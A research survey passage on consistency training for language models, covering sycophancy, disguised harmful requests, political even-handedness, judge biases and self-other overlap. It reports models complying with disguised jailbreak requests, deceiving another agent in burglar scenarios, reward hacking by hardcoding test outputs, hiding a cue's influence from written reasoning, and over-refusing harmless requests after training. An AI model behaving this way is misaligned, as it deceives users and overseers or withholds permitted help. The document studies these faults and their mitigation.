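Training on the older responses lowered Gemini's general accuracy by 24 points, a problem Irpan and colleagues call capability staleness. They also describe specification staleness, which occurs when a developer changes the rules for how a model should respond but keeps training on responses that follow the old rules. Consistency training avoids both problems because the developer generates new responses from the current model each time.

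### Results on disguised requests

For disguised requests, Irpan and colleagues kept only cases where the model refused the direct request but complied with the disguised version. This left between 830 and 1,330 examples per model. They tested the trained models on two collections of disguised harmful requests, and on two small collections of harmless requests that only look harmful. Here the older responses came from the previous generation of models, which for Gemini was 2.0 Flash. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash were:

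| Training | Complied with harmful requests, ClearHarm | Complied with harmful requests, WildguardTest | Answered harmless requests, XSTest | Answered harmless requests, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Older responses | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |

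BCT almost eliminated compliance on ClearHarm, but the model also refused about a quarter of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak. This may be because every training target was a refusal, so the model could fit the data by refusing any request that looked disguised. Invariance would also require it to answer harmless requests framed the same way, but it saw no such examples in training. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would solve the problem.

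The evidence on older data is also less clear here. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered more of the harmless WildJailbreak requests when trained on responses from Gemini 2.0 Flash than after BCT. On Gemma 3 4B, training on older responses reduced compliance on ClearHarm from 88.8% to 3.9%, compared with 33.7% after BCT, but the model then answered 81.9% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, compared with 92.4% after BCT. General accuracy was 0.5 to 1.6 points lower with older responses than with BCT on all three models where the researchers compared them. This loss may be smaller than the one with GPT-3.5-Turbo's responses because the older responses here came from models only one generation old, whereas GPT-3.5-Turbo was far weaker than Gemini 2.5 Flash.

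BCT and ACT appear to change the model in different ways. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B with BCT, its responses became more consistent, but the distance between its activations on clean and cued prompts increased. A model can therefore give invariant answers without having invariant activations.

### How far a cue shifts the answer

A model sometimes chooses the suggested wrong answer even without a cue, so counting these choices alone overstates sycophancy. The biased reasoning rate corrects for this:

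P(suggested answer | cue) − P(suggested answer | no cue).

If a model chooses the suggested option 30% of the time with the cue and 10% without it, the cue makes that choice 20 percentage points more likely.

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, used this measure to compare four methods on five models. Two were BCT and ACT. The third matches attention patterns, and the fourth matches the activations inside the layers that process each token separately (the MLP layers). The table gives the shift in percentage points on held-out prompts:

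| Model | Before training | BCT | ACT | Matching attention | Matching MLP activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.6 | 41.8 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 10.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.7 | 17.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 3.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.3 | 12.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 25.2 | 13.3 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 30.9 | 33.1 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 8.6 |

The three internal methods removed most or nearly all of the shift, while BCT removed much less and made Qwen3 8B slightly worse. General accuracy changed by at most 1.6 points in any run.

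These results are hard to reconcile with those of Irpan and colleagues, who found BCT and ACT about equally effective at reducing sycophancy. The two groups used different training data and settings, so the difference may not come from the methods.

Even the best methods did not remove sycophancy in general. On a separate Anthropic benchmark, where a model without sycophancy would score 50%, the average score fell from 90% to between 78% and 84% after training.

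Matching attention reduced compliance with disguised requests on ClearHarm from 51% to 23% for Gemma 3 4B, but increased it from 6% to 27% for Qwen3 4B, which had refused almost all of them before training. BCT had little effect on most models, which again differed from the earlier experiments.

Training on one kind of cue can also change how a model responds to another. When Gautam and colleagues trained Gemma 3 27B with BCT on disguised requests, the sycophantic shift fell to 42% of its original size. In another experiment, they used BCT to train the model to stay calm when a user repeatedly rejected its answers. The model learned to do so, but its compliance with disguised harmful requests rose from 49% to 87%. They attribute this to the model learning to stay engaged under pressure, even when it should refuse.

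### Cues that differ from the training cue

The paper that introduced BCT tested nine forms of biased reasoning and found that training on one also reduced the other eight. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) found weaker transfer. They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on suggested answers that always came before the question. BCT, ACT and attention matching all reduced sycophancy for this cue, but helped less with five other kinds of cue.

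The models also learned to ignore the cue mainly in the positions where it had appeared during training. For cues that the original Llama model followed about equally often, ACT removed 82% of the harmful effect when the cue came before the answer options, but only 17% when it came after them. Training BCT with cues in several positions made it work better on cues at the end of the prompt, but on Llama this halved its effect on cues at the start.

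Part of BCT's effect may come from training a model on its own answers, regardless of the cue. As a control, Gupta and colleagues trained models on their own answers to prompts without cues. For Gemma, this gave two thirds of BCT's improvement on the cue used in BCT training, but it made Llama follow cues more often.

A small set of attention heads carries the influence of a cue to the answer. After training, replacing the activations of these heads with those from the clean prompt corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors, while doing the same with random heads corrected at most 12%. Consistency training had apparently weakened the influence of the cue without removing the mechanism behind it.

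### Training on current responses

BCT saves its target responses before training starts. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, instead correct the responses that the model gives during training. At each step:

1. The model in training (the student) responds to the prompt with the cue.
2. A frozen copy of the original model (the teacher) receives the clean prompt and calculates the probability of each token in the student's response.
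3. Training makes a token less likely if the student gave it a higher probability than the teacher did, and more likely if the student gave it a lower one.

The method subtracts the logarithm of the teacher's probability from the logarithm of the student's. For example, if the student gives the suggested answer a probability of 0.8 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the difference is ln(0.8/0.1), or about 2.1, so training discourages that answer. The average difference is zero only when the student with the cue gives the same probabilities as the teacher without it.

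In tests on three models, on-policy training reduced sycophancy more than BCT did. Qwen3-8B chose the suggested wrong answer 16.5% of the time before training, 12.9% after BCT and 8.6% after on-policy training. Without a cue, it chose the same option about 6% of the time in all three cases. The cue therefore raised the rate by 10.3 percentage points before training, 6.6 after BCT and 2.5 after on-policy training, which is a larger relative improvement than in the raw rates.

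Both methods blocked nearly all disguised requests from a fixed collection. Han and colleagues then trained a separate attacking model against each finished model. According to the paper's appendix, these attacks succeeded on 16.9%, 12.0% and 0% of harmful requests after BCT, and on at most 1.2% after on-policy training. The main text gives different figures for BCT, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

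The larger difference was in general ability. The following scores are from models trained on disguised requests:

| Model and test | Before training | BCT | On-policy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, mathematics | 90.6% | 6.8% | 88.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b, graduate-level science | 62.6% | 3.5% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 80.8% | 57.4% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, graduate-level science | 57.1% | 16.7% | 37.9% |
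| Qwen3-4B, following instructions | 84.3% | 45.3% | 68.4% |

On-policy training prevented the collapse of gpt-oss-20b, but Qwen3-8B still lost about 20 points in both mathematics and science, so the degradation was not "minimal" in every case.

The comparison may also exaggerate the damage from BCT. In these runs, BCT used a learning rate ten times higher than on-policy training and went through its 100 harmful requests five to nine times. Irpan and colleagues trained for only one pass, and general accuracy hardly changed. Han and colleagues attribute the losses to the model memorising the wording of the fixed responses, but they did not separate this from the effects of the learning rate and the number of passes.

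On-policy training is also slower because the model has to generate new responses throughout. Three training runs on sycophancy took about 48 hours in total, compared with about 2.5 hours for six runs with fixed responses.

### Matching only the answer

BCT trains a model to give the same response with or without the cue, including the reasoning before the answer. The saved response never mentions the cue, because the clean prompt doesn't contain one. A model could therefore learn to stop mentioning the cue while still following it, which would make the bias harder to detect from its written reasoning.

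*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of this in Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b. On questions where the cue had changed the answer, the models mentioned the cue much less often after BCT.

Their alternative, rate matching, compares only how often the model chooses the suggested answer. Suppose it does so in 40% of its responses with the cue and 5% without it. A response with the cue then receives the reward

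−(0.40 − 0.05)(T − 0.40),

where T is 1 if the response chooses the suggested answer and 0 otherwise. The reward is −0.21 for following the cue and +0.14 for not following it. As the two rates approach each other, both rewards shrink to zero. The reward does not depend on whether the response mentions the cue.

BCT did better than rate matching on the cue used in training. On other cues, rate matching did as well as BCT on Llama and better on gpt-oss-20b, where BCT gave no significant improvement on average. Rate matching mostly preserved the models' tendency to mention the cue, except for gpt-oss-20b on the training cue. It needed only 64 questions, compared with at least 2,000 for BCT, but used 128 responses to each version of every question.

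### When the clean response is good enough

All these methods copy behaviour from one prompt to another, so they work only if the model already behaves well on the clean prompt. If it complies with a direct harmful request, consistency training teaches it to comply with the disguised versions too. Irpan and colleagues filtered their data for this reason. Gupta and colleagues cite earlier work in which consistency training increased sycophancy in models that researchers had deliberately made sycophantic.

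The same filter can leave few examples to train on. Gautam and colleagues began with 400 harmful requests and kept those that the model refused when asked directly but answered when the request was disguised. Only 65 remained for Qwen3 4B, because it already refused nearly everything.

BCT can make a model more consistent without making it more accurate, because the clean answer to a factual question is sometimes wrong. In that case, BCT trains the model to repeat its mistake, even if the user suggests the correct answer. In Gupta and colleagues' data, the cue was correct for 239 of the 1,213 training questions, and Gemma's saved answer differed from it in 144 of those cases.

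A clean prompt must also exist. Some models favour answer options in certain positions, but a developer can't write a multiple-choice question whose options have no order. Rate matching could still work, because it can move the rates for several versions of the question towards their average without treating any version as clean.

Sometimes the better prompt is the one with more information. Han and colleagues gave the teacher a relevant safety fact, such as that small children should not eat whole cherry tomatoes, and withheld it from the student. On-policy training taught the student to mention such hazards without a reminder. In subject areas that the training data did not cover, on-policy training did better than training on fixed responses for two of three models.

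### Cues that are partly relevant

A user's opinion is sometimes evidence, so ignoring it is correct only if it provides no information about the answer. *Pander Score* (2026) points out that a patient who changes their mind because of a doctor's diagnosis is not being sycophantic.

We can calculate how much a suggestion should matter on a question with four options. Suppose that the user is right with probability r and otherwise chooses one of the three wrong options at random, independently of the model's own errors. The suggestion then multiplies the odds of the suggested answer, relative to any other option, by

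3r/(1 − r).

For r = 25%, this factor is 1 and the model should ignore the suggestion. For r = 70%, it is 7. If the model initially gives B a probability of 60% and A 20%, and this user suggests A, the probability of A should rise to about 64%. An expert's suggestion can therefore justify changing the answer, and a symmetry that prevents the change would make the model worse.

Consistency training does not seem to teach models to distinguish correct suggestions from wrong ones. Gupta and colleagues took questions that each model answered wrongly on its own, and added a suggestion of either the correct answer or a different wrong answer. Before training, the models followed each kind of suggestion more than half of the time. After training, they followed both kinds far less often, and the drop was about as large for correct suggestions as for wrong ones.

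The training data gave the models little reason to use the suggestions, because only about 20% were correct, slightly worse than random guessing on questions with four options. Gupta and colleagues tried to preserve the influence of correct suggestions by changing BCT's targets. One version shifted the saved answers towards the suggestion, as if the user were right 80% of the time. Another used the true answers to remove or correct bad targets. Both preserved more of the influence of correct suggestions, but also more of the influence of wrong ones. Weakening the invariance has the same drawback, because it does not help the model tell good suggestions from bad ones. These experiments used two small models that answered with a single letter. Larger models that reason before answering may be more selective.

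Current commercial models show a similar trade-off without any consistency training. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) compared suggestions from the user with suggestions from apparently reliable sources, such as a textbook or an expert. Half the suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and the reliable source's 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it also makes less use of good information.

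Part of this difference could come from how confident each model is in its first answer. But when Shapira and colleagues gave the same models instructions against sycophancy, these also reduced the influence of reliable sources, even though they mentioned only the user. Telling the models that the user would never see the answer made little difference, which suggests that a desire for approval is not the main cause. The researchers argue that factual sycophancy comes from a generally useful process in which the model updates its answer on new information but gives an unsupported claim too much weight.

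Ordinary training against sycophancy can have the same side effect. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested how models responded when a user tentatively suggested the correct answer to 1,000 questions they had first answered wrongly. Models fine-tuned to resist sycophancy accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of these corrections. The paper's method, which uses reinforcement learning to improve the model's reasoning, raised acceptance to between 64.8% and 79.6% and still reduced sycophancy.

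Many tests of consistency training would miss this problem because they contain only wrong suggestions. Han and colleagues, for example, included appeals to authority, such as a claim that a leading expert supports an answer, but the answer was always wrong, so a model could get a perfect score by ignoring experts. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, that a correction must improve the model's response to real evidence without making it yield more to unsupported claims.

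A developer can avoid part of the problem by training only on cues that carry no evidence, such as a bare preference for one option, and excluding those with arguments, sources or relevant experience. But Gupta and colleagues used bare suggestions, and the correct ones still lost their influence. They cite other researchers who rewarded correct answers when half of the cues were right and half were wrong, and whose models continued to perform well when the cue was right. This approach requires known answers, so it loses the main convenience of consistency training, where the model supplies its own targets.

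## Training language models to treat counterparts alike

Some symmetries exchange two things that a model should treat in the same way, such as two opposing politicians or two answers that it has to compare. The responses should correspond, but they will rarely be identical. A critique of socialism and a critique of capitalism need different facts, although both should be equally thorough and fair. If x is a request about one counterpart and g·x is the same request about the other, the symmetry requires

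s(f(g·x)) = s(f(x)),

where f(x) is the model's response and s measures a property such as its tone or helpfulness.

Bias-augmented consistency training uses the response to the clean prompt as its target. With counterparts, neither response can serve as the target for the other, so the developer needs another way to define equal treatment.

### Covert political bias

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) study what they call covert political bias, where a model takes no open political position but handles matching requests about the left and the right differently. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a ten-point critique of Christianity, but declined to make a "blanket attack" on Islam and criticised particular laws and movements instead. Either response might seem reasonable by itself, so the bias is visible only when we compare the two.

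They describe 38 techniques that can produce such differences, in seven categories:

| Category | Example of unequal treatment |
|---|---|
| Information selection | Listing one policy's costs and the other's benefits |
| Framing and emphasis | Using one side's label, such as "death tax" for inheritance tax |
| Linguistic manipulation | Writing that one side "noted" something and the other "claimed" it |
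| Agency and causality | "Mistakes were made" for one side, "the CEO made mistakes" for the other |
| Sourcing and authority | Citing a "respected analyst" for one side and a "partisan blogger" for the other |
| Rhetorical deflection | Answering a criticism of one side by pointing to a similar fault in its opponent |
| Epistemic double standards | Demanding more proof for one side's claims |

The test set has 50 pairs of topics, including regulation and deregulation, Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, and labour unions and the Chamber of Commerce. The prompts ask the model to explain how each topic is good, bad, right or wrong. Each of these four requests is worded in five ways, which gives 1,000 pairs of requests.

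Sentiment consistency measures whether the two responses in a pair are framed equally. A language model judge reads both and rates them as showing no bias, slight bias or frequent bias. For helpfulness consistency, a judge reads each response separately and rates it as unhelpful, partially helpful or helpful. Phan and colleagues average each kind of rating over the test set and report the result as a percentage.

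A model can do well on either measure without treating people fairly. A model that hedges on every political question is balanced but not useful, while one that adopts whatever slant the request invites is helpful but manipulates the reader in a different direction each time.

Despite its name, helpfulness consistency does not compare the two sides. A model that fully helped with every request about the left and refused every request about the right would score 50%, the same as a model that partly helped with both.

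### Rewarding balance and substance together

Political Consistency Training (PCT) uses reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. A language model selected about 500 topics from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues, each with a clear left–right divide in US or Western politics. The researchers used 500 prompts for each of the two measures.

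The helpfulness prompts are questions about how good or bad a position, policy or person is, and they cover both sides of each topic. A judge scores each response from 0 to 5. The reward rises from −4 for a refusal or extreme hedging to +2 for a direct and thoughtful answer.

The sentiment prompts simply ask the model to "tell me about" a topic. Before training, Gemini 3.1 Pro writes two anchor responses for each topic, one with a subtle left-wing slant and one with a subtle right-wing slant. The judge then places the model's response on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is the midpoint between the anchors. It also scores the response for substance, and the reward is the product of a balance score and a substance score:

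| Response | At the midpoint | Leaning to one side | Strongly slanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantive | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Avoids committing to anything | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Broken or useless | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the two scores were added, a balanced but useless response would get 4 + 0, the same total as a substantive but strongly slanted one with 1 + 3. Multiplying them gives useless responses zero, so a substantive answer with a mild slant scores higher than a balanced evasion.

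PCT never compares the model's responses to two counterparts during training. The symmetry depends on the anchors being equally far from a neutral answer. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that if the distances differ, the midpoint is not neutral and the model learns the resulting slant. Using another judge to check the anchors, they found 97.6% of Gemini's pairs usable but only 44.6% of GPT-5.5's, mainly because GPT-5.5's left-wing and right-wing versions were too similar. They have not tested anchors written by people.

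### Results on political requests

Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, an open model with about 14 billion weights. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the judge during training, and GPT-5.5 was the judge for the final scores:

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after PCT | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
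| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |

The trained model had the highest average on both measures, although Grok 4.1 Fast had better sentiment consistency on two of the five wordings. Three other judges also ranked the trained model first, but its sentiment score ranged from 45.2% to 61.5% depending on the judge. Considerable bias therefore remains. On a scale where 100% means no bias, 50% slight bias and 0% frequent bias, the average pair was still between no bias and slight bias.

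Instructions alone did not have the same effect. Anthropic's public system prompt for even-handedness raised the sentiment consistency of Claude Opus 4.7 from 39.3% to 50.8%, but lowered its helpfulness consistency from 64.3% to 52.4%. The average of the two measures did not rise steadily in newer models either. It was 64.7% for GPT-5, 43.0% for GPT-5.2 and 57.2% for GPT-5.5.

The judges in training and testing used the same list of 38 techniques, so the model may partly have learned to satisfy that list. Tests built by other researchers are therefore more informative. One uses a public dataset from Anthropic to measure whether a model treats opposing requests the same way, by helping with both or declining both. On this test, Qwen3-14B's score rose from 82% to 98%, compared with 91% for the best commercial model tested, and its refusals fell from 4% to zero.

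Another test asks the model to choose between outcomes that affect different groups of people. From these choices, researchers estimate how many people in one group the model treats as equivalent to one person in a reference group. A factor of 1 means equal value. Converting the reported averages from logarithms gives these typical factors:

| Groups compared | Before PCT | After PCT |
|---|---|---|
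| Race | 38 | 3.3 |
| Political orientation | 28 | 4.8 |
| Religion | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| Public figures | 35 | 15 |

None of the training prompts asked the model to value lives, so this is a substantial transfer. But the model is still far from equal treatment, especially of public figures, where it continued to give a few polarising people very low values.

The experiments cover single exchanges, mostly about American topics. A user who mentions a political opinion early in a long conversation might still get different treatment, and PCT does not test for this.

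### Self-other overlap

To deceive someone, a model has to handle that person's question differently from its own. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) try to reduce deception by making the model's activations more similar when it processes matching inputs about itself and about someone else. The idea comes from empathy research, which found that unusually altruistic people's brains respond more similarly to their own distress and to other people's.

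The method uses pairs of prompts. In one prompt of each pair, the model has the goal of stealing an object and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, Bob has that goal and the model has to suggest a room to Bob. The loss is the mean squared difference between the two prompts' activations at the attention output of a single layer. Training three language models with five random seeds each took about 65 minutes in total on one graphics processor.

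In the test scenario, the model and a burglar called Bob both want to steal an expensive object. Only the model knows which room it is in, and Bob asks. Carauleanu and colleagues count a response as deceptive if it sends Bob to the room with the cheap object. They also tried two new scenarios, a treasure hunt and an escape room, in which all three models deceived Bob in at least 98% of cases before training:

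| Model | Burglar, before | Burglar, told to be honest | Burglar, after training | Treasure hunt, after | Escape room, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% | 99.7% | 59.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 100% | 9.4% | 0% | 6.6% |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 100% | 2.7% | 0% | 0.5% |

Asking for honesty had almost no effect, while the training greatly reduced deception in the burglar scenario. The reduction carried over well to the new scenarios in the two larger models but poorly in Mistral. The conference abstract of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* gives different figures for Mistral, a fall from 95.2% to 15.9%, but the effect is similar in size.

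The burglar test cannot show whether the model became honest. If it were choosing a room for itself, it would name the one with the expensive object, which is also the honest answer to Bob. A model that ignored who was asking would therefore pass. A stricter test would use a case where the two answers differ, such as one where Bob is looking for the exit and the model is looking for the treasure.

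The internal measurements are also mixed. Averaged over the MLP layers, the difference between activations fell by about half in CalmeRys and by about a quarter in Mistral. It did not change in Gemma's MLP layers, so the researchers measured the attention layers instead, where it fell from 11 to 7.7.

Another experiment used two simple agents in a simulated space with a goal and a fake goal. The blue agent knew which was which, and the red agent followed it. The researchers first trained the blue agent with a reward for luring the red agent to the fake goal. They then added a loss that made the blue agent's activations similar whether or not the red agent was nearby. Although the reward for deception remained, the blue agent behaved more like an honest agent than a deceptive one. Overlap, averaged over at least 500 episodes, also distinguished honest agents from deceptive ones without error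 in this environment.

The team that proposed the method produced these results, using only simple scenarios. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) criticises the approach as driven mainly by intuition and points out that it depends on correctly identifying which activations represent the model and which represent others. Carauleanu and colleagues note that a model might deceive itself or answer the training prompts incoherently, and they have not yet tested models that hide their aims over a long period.

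### Judges that favour a position or a length

Developers often use a language model to compare two answers, either to evaluate other models or to provide a reward during training. If A and B are the answers and J(A, B) is positive when the judge prefers A, then a judge that ignores the order satisfies

J(B, A) as a preference for B = −J(A, B) as a preference for A.

Swapping the order of two answers should not change which one a judging model picks. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested this on 1,120 pairs of answers. Llama 3 8B gave inconsistent verdicts across the two orders for 76.2% of pairs, Qwen3 4B for 44.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for 25.3%.

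The preferred position varies between models. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports many cases where a judge favoured the same position in both orders. In 908 order-dependent comparisons, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the later answer both times in 794 and the earlier answer both times in one. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the later answer, in 273 of 329 cases, and DeepSeek V4 Flash had a weaker preference in the same direction.

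The simplest correction is to run the judge twice, once with the answers in each order. Suppose A is better by 0.3 points, but the judge adds 0.5 to whichever answer comes second. With A first, A's lead is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so B wins. With A second, A's lead is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. The average lead is 0.3, which is the real difference. This is the same as averaging a finished model over a group. If the judge gives only a verdict and no score, each answer wins once, so the developer learns only that the judge doesn't consistently prefer either one.

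A consistent judge can still be wrong, so we also need to compare its ratings with those of people. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) did this for judges that choose a score from a written list. Some models chose the first item on a five-point list too often, and others the last. The researchers rearranged the list so that every score appeared equally often in every position, then averaged the results. The averaged scores agreed with human ratings better than scores from a fixed order did in 8 of 12 comparisons. The other four were inconclusive, and only strongly biased judges improved.

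Training the judge to be consistent could make the second query unnecessary. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) argues that ordinary reinforcement learning does not train for consistency, because it rewards each order separately. *FairJudge* (2026) also includes consistency in the judge's training objective.

A preference for long answers is harder to correct, because a developer can't swap the lengths of two answers without rewriting them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses a model to rewrite the worse answer in a pair so that it is longer, vaguer or has more jargon, then trains the reward model to prefer the unchanged better answer. This substantially reduced all five biases in the study, most of all those towards jargon and vagueness. But the lengthened answer is always the rejected one, so these pairs teach the reward model to penalise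 length, and too many of them could make it prefer short answers.

Correcting for length bias can also increase it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) adjusted rewards using an estimate of length taken from the model's activations. On data unlike the data used to fit the correction, one model's correlation between length and reward rose from 0.37 to 0.44. The researchers had expected the adjustment to be small because developers had already trained such models to avoid a length bias.

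### When counterparts differ

All these methods assume that the counterparts do not differ in any way that should affect the response. If they do, the symmetry is false. In the physical experiments above, enforcing a false symmetry sometimes gave much larger errors than using no symmetry.

Training a model to ignore the order of two independent answers is the safest case, because the developer chose the order and it is unrelated to the answers' quality. Training it to ignore length is less clearly safe, since a longer answer may contain more useful information. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* reports that tests showed no loss of reward model quality after training against several biases at once, but a good average score could still hide poor results on questions that need long answers.

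For self-other overlap, the problem is that the model must often distinguish itself from the user. "Do you have a biological body?" and "Does the user have a biological body?" should get different answers. If someone asks a robot for a sandwich, the robot should not make one for itself. Carauleanu and colleagues give three replies:

- In language models, they change a single layer and use prompts from a specific situation, so other distinctions should survive.
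- In the simulated agents, they add a term that penalises changes in movement, which limits how far the overlap can go.
- They plan to add a similar term for language models in larger experiments.

They tested the first reply directly by asking the model where Bob thought an object was, after the model and Bob had seen it in different places. Mistral and Gemma still answered every question correctly after training, while CalmeRys fell from 100% to 95.2%. Scores on MT-Bench, a general test of conversation, were unchanged for Mistral and fell by about 0.4 points out of 10 for the other two. These results show that the models could still track another person's beliefs, but not that they could still distinguish another person's needs from their own, which the sandwich example requires.

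In politics, the objection is that equal treatment can produce false balance. Two policies may be counterparts in public debate even though the evidence for one is much stronger. Suppose an accurate account of a topic falls at 2 on PCT's scale because the facts favour the left-wing position. The reward table gives 6 to a substantive response that reports them accurately and 12 to one that moves to the midpoint. If the facts favoured the right, an accurate response at 4 would also get 6, and moving to the midpoint would again get 12.

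Phan and colleagues anticipate this by including false balance, which they define as giving equal weight to a consensus view and a fringe view, in the list of techniques the judge has when it scores a response. They also state that PCT affects only the contested gap between left-wing and right-wing framings and maintains consensus positions. The protection therefore depends on the judge recognising a consensus and giving the accurate response a score of 3.

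They do not test this claim. Their evaluations measure framing, helpfulness, the value placed on lives and policy preferences, but not whether the model remains accurate on topics where the evidence favours one side. The helpfulness score cannot show this either, because it rewards a persuasive case for whatever the user requested and penalises long counterarguments.

PCT also affects the model's own preferences. When Phan and colleagues asked it to choose between US policy proposals, its position on a left–right scale was −8.1 before PCT and −5.0 after. On the same scale, Joe Biden's simulated preferences scored −9.4 and Donald Trump's +9.7. The researchers warn that the midpoint on an issue is not necessarily the consensus position. They suggest that developers could instead aim for the preferences of a citizens' assembly, a group of randomly selected people who discuss a policy before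 making recommendations.

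## Checking the result and recognising when the fault has been entrenched

A model can satisfy a symmetry perfectly and still be wrong on every input. A constant function f, for example, satisfies f(g·x) = f(x) for every transformation g, so a symmetry penalty alone cannot exclude it. The rest of the training has to exclude it, which requires a source of correct answers.

Comparing a model's answers to two versions of each question, where both versions have the same correct answer, gives only a lower bound on its error rate. If the two answers differ on 20% of the questions, at least one answer in each of those pairs is wrong, so at least 10% of all its answers are wrong. If they never differ, the lower bound is zero, and the real error rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

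The risk of entrenching a fault is greatest in consistency training, which can spread a fault in the model's own outputs to prompts it used to handle correctly.

### Consistency training on deliberately faulty models

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this at the UK AI Security Institute. They fine-tuned open language models with 7 to 70 billion weights to produce 108 models, each with one of four faults:

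- **Reward hacking:** the model passes a test without doing the task, for example by writing the expected results of the test cases into its code.
- **Emergent misalignment:** after training on subtly risky financial advice, the model also gives harmful answers on other subjects.
- **Spurious correlation:** the model rates a restaurant review as positive because it mentions the ambience.
- **Sycophancy:** the model confirms a user's wrong answer to a problem about greatest common divisors. Its training examples contained only correct user answers, but it learned to confirm wrong ones too.

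They then applied seven consistency methods. Five of them generate responses to new prompts and fine-tune the model on the results:

- Self-confidence samples three responses and keeps the one to which the model gives the highest average log-probability per token.
- Diverse decoding generates three responses with different sampling procedures and keeps the one that a separate ranking model scores highest.
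- Multi-view consistency asks for the answer in three formats and keeps the standard answer only if it agrees with at least one of the other two.
- Self-refinement asks the model to improve its own draft.
- Self-rewarding asks the model to score its own response and trains it on the response with the score attached.

The other two are bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) and activation consistency training (ACT), which use pairs of prompts, one with a cue and one without. The table gives the average change in the fault rate, in percentage points, for models with 7 to 20 billion weights. The share of runs in which the rate fell is in brackets.

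| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | −2.8 (44%) | 0.0 (45%) | +2.2 (28%) | +4.2 (12%) |
| Diverse decoding | −27.7 (80%) | +0.2 (38%) | −3.9 (61%) | −1.7 (42%) |
| Multi-view consistency | −2.0 (44%) | −1.4 (74%) | +2.5 (36%) | +4.2 (20%) |
| Self-refinement | −11.6 (80%) | −5.3 (76%) | +0.1 (48%) | +7.8 (24%) |
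| Self-rewarding | −1.5 (40%) | −1.9 (68%) | −2.7 (60%) | +6.0 (24%) |
| BCT | −48.5 (95%) | −17.5 (95%) | −13.2 (70%) | +10.0 (35%) |
| ACT | −55.2 (100%) | −17.2 (95%) | +9.5 (30%) | +18.8 (10%) |

Across all methods and model sizes, emergent misalignment fell in 72% of runs and reward hacking in 63%. Spurious correlation fell in half of them, as it would by chance, and sycophancy in only 25%. Individual runs varied widely. For diverse decoding on reward hacking, the standard deviation of the change was 28.6 points, slightly more than the average change. After correction for multiple comparisons, only six of the 28 combinations were statistically significant: BCT and ACT each reduced both reward hacking and emergent misalignment, while self-confidence and ACT each increased sycophancy.

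The increase in sycophancy seems to contradict Irpan and colleagues, who reduced sycophancy with the same two paired-prompt methods. Africa and Mani point out that the earlier experiments started from ordinary models, whose responses to clean prompts were mostly not sycophantic. Their own models were already sycophantic, so the responses to clean prompts often contained the fault. This explanation does not fit their task very well, because the clean prompt in their example only asks for the greatest common divisor of two numbers and contains no answer from the user for the model to agree with.

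Damage to the models' general ability may be part of the reason. After BCT and ACT, the models averaged 26% and 28% on MMLU, where random guessing gives 25%, compared with 52% to 53% after the other methods. A model scoring near 25% may be unable to carry out a reward hack or correct a user's arithmetic. But the size of the damage is uncertain because the paper's figures on ability conflict. The same 482 runs average 52% to 53% when grouped by method but only about 33% when grouped by model.

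A developer also can't assume that a result from a small model will hold for a large one. Africa and Mani tried the five response-generating methods once on each of two models with 70 billion weights. Reward hacking rose in all ten runs, by 23 points on average, although it had usually fallen in the smaller models. Emergent misalignment fell in all ten runs, by 22 points on average.

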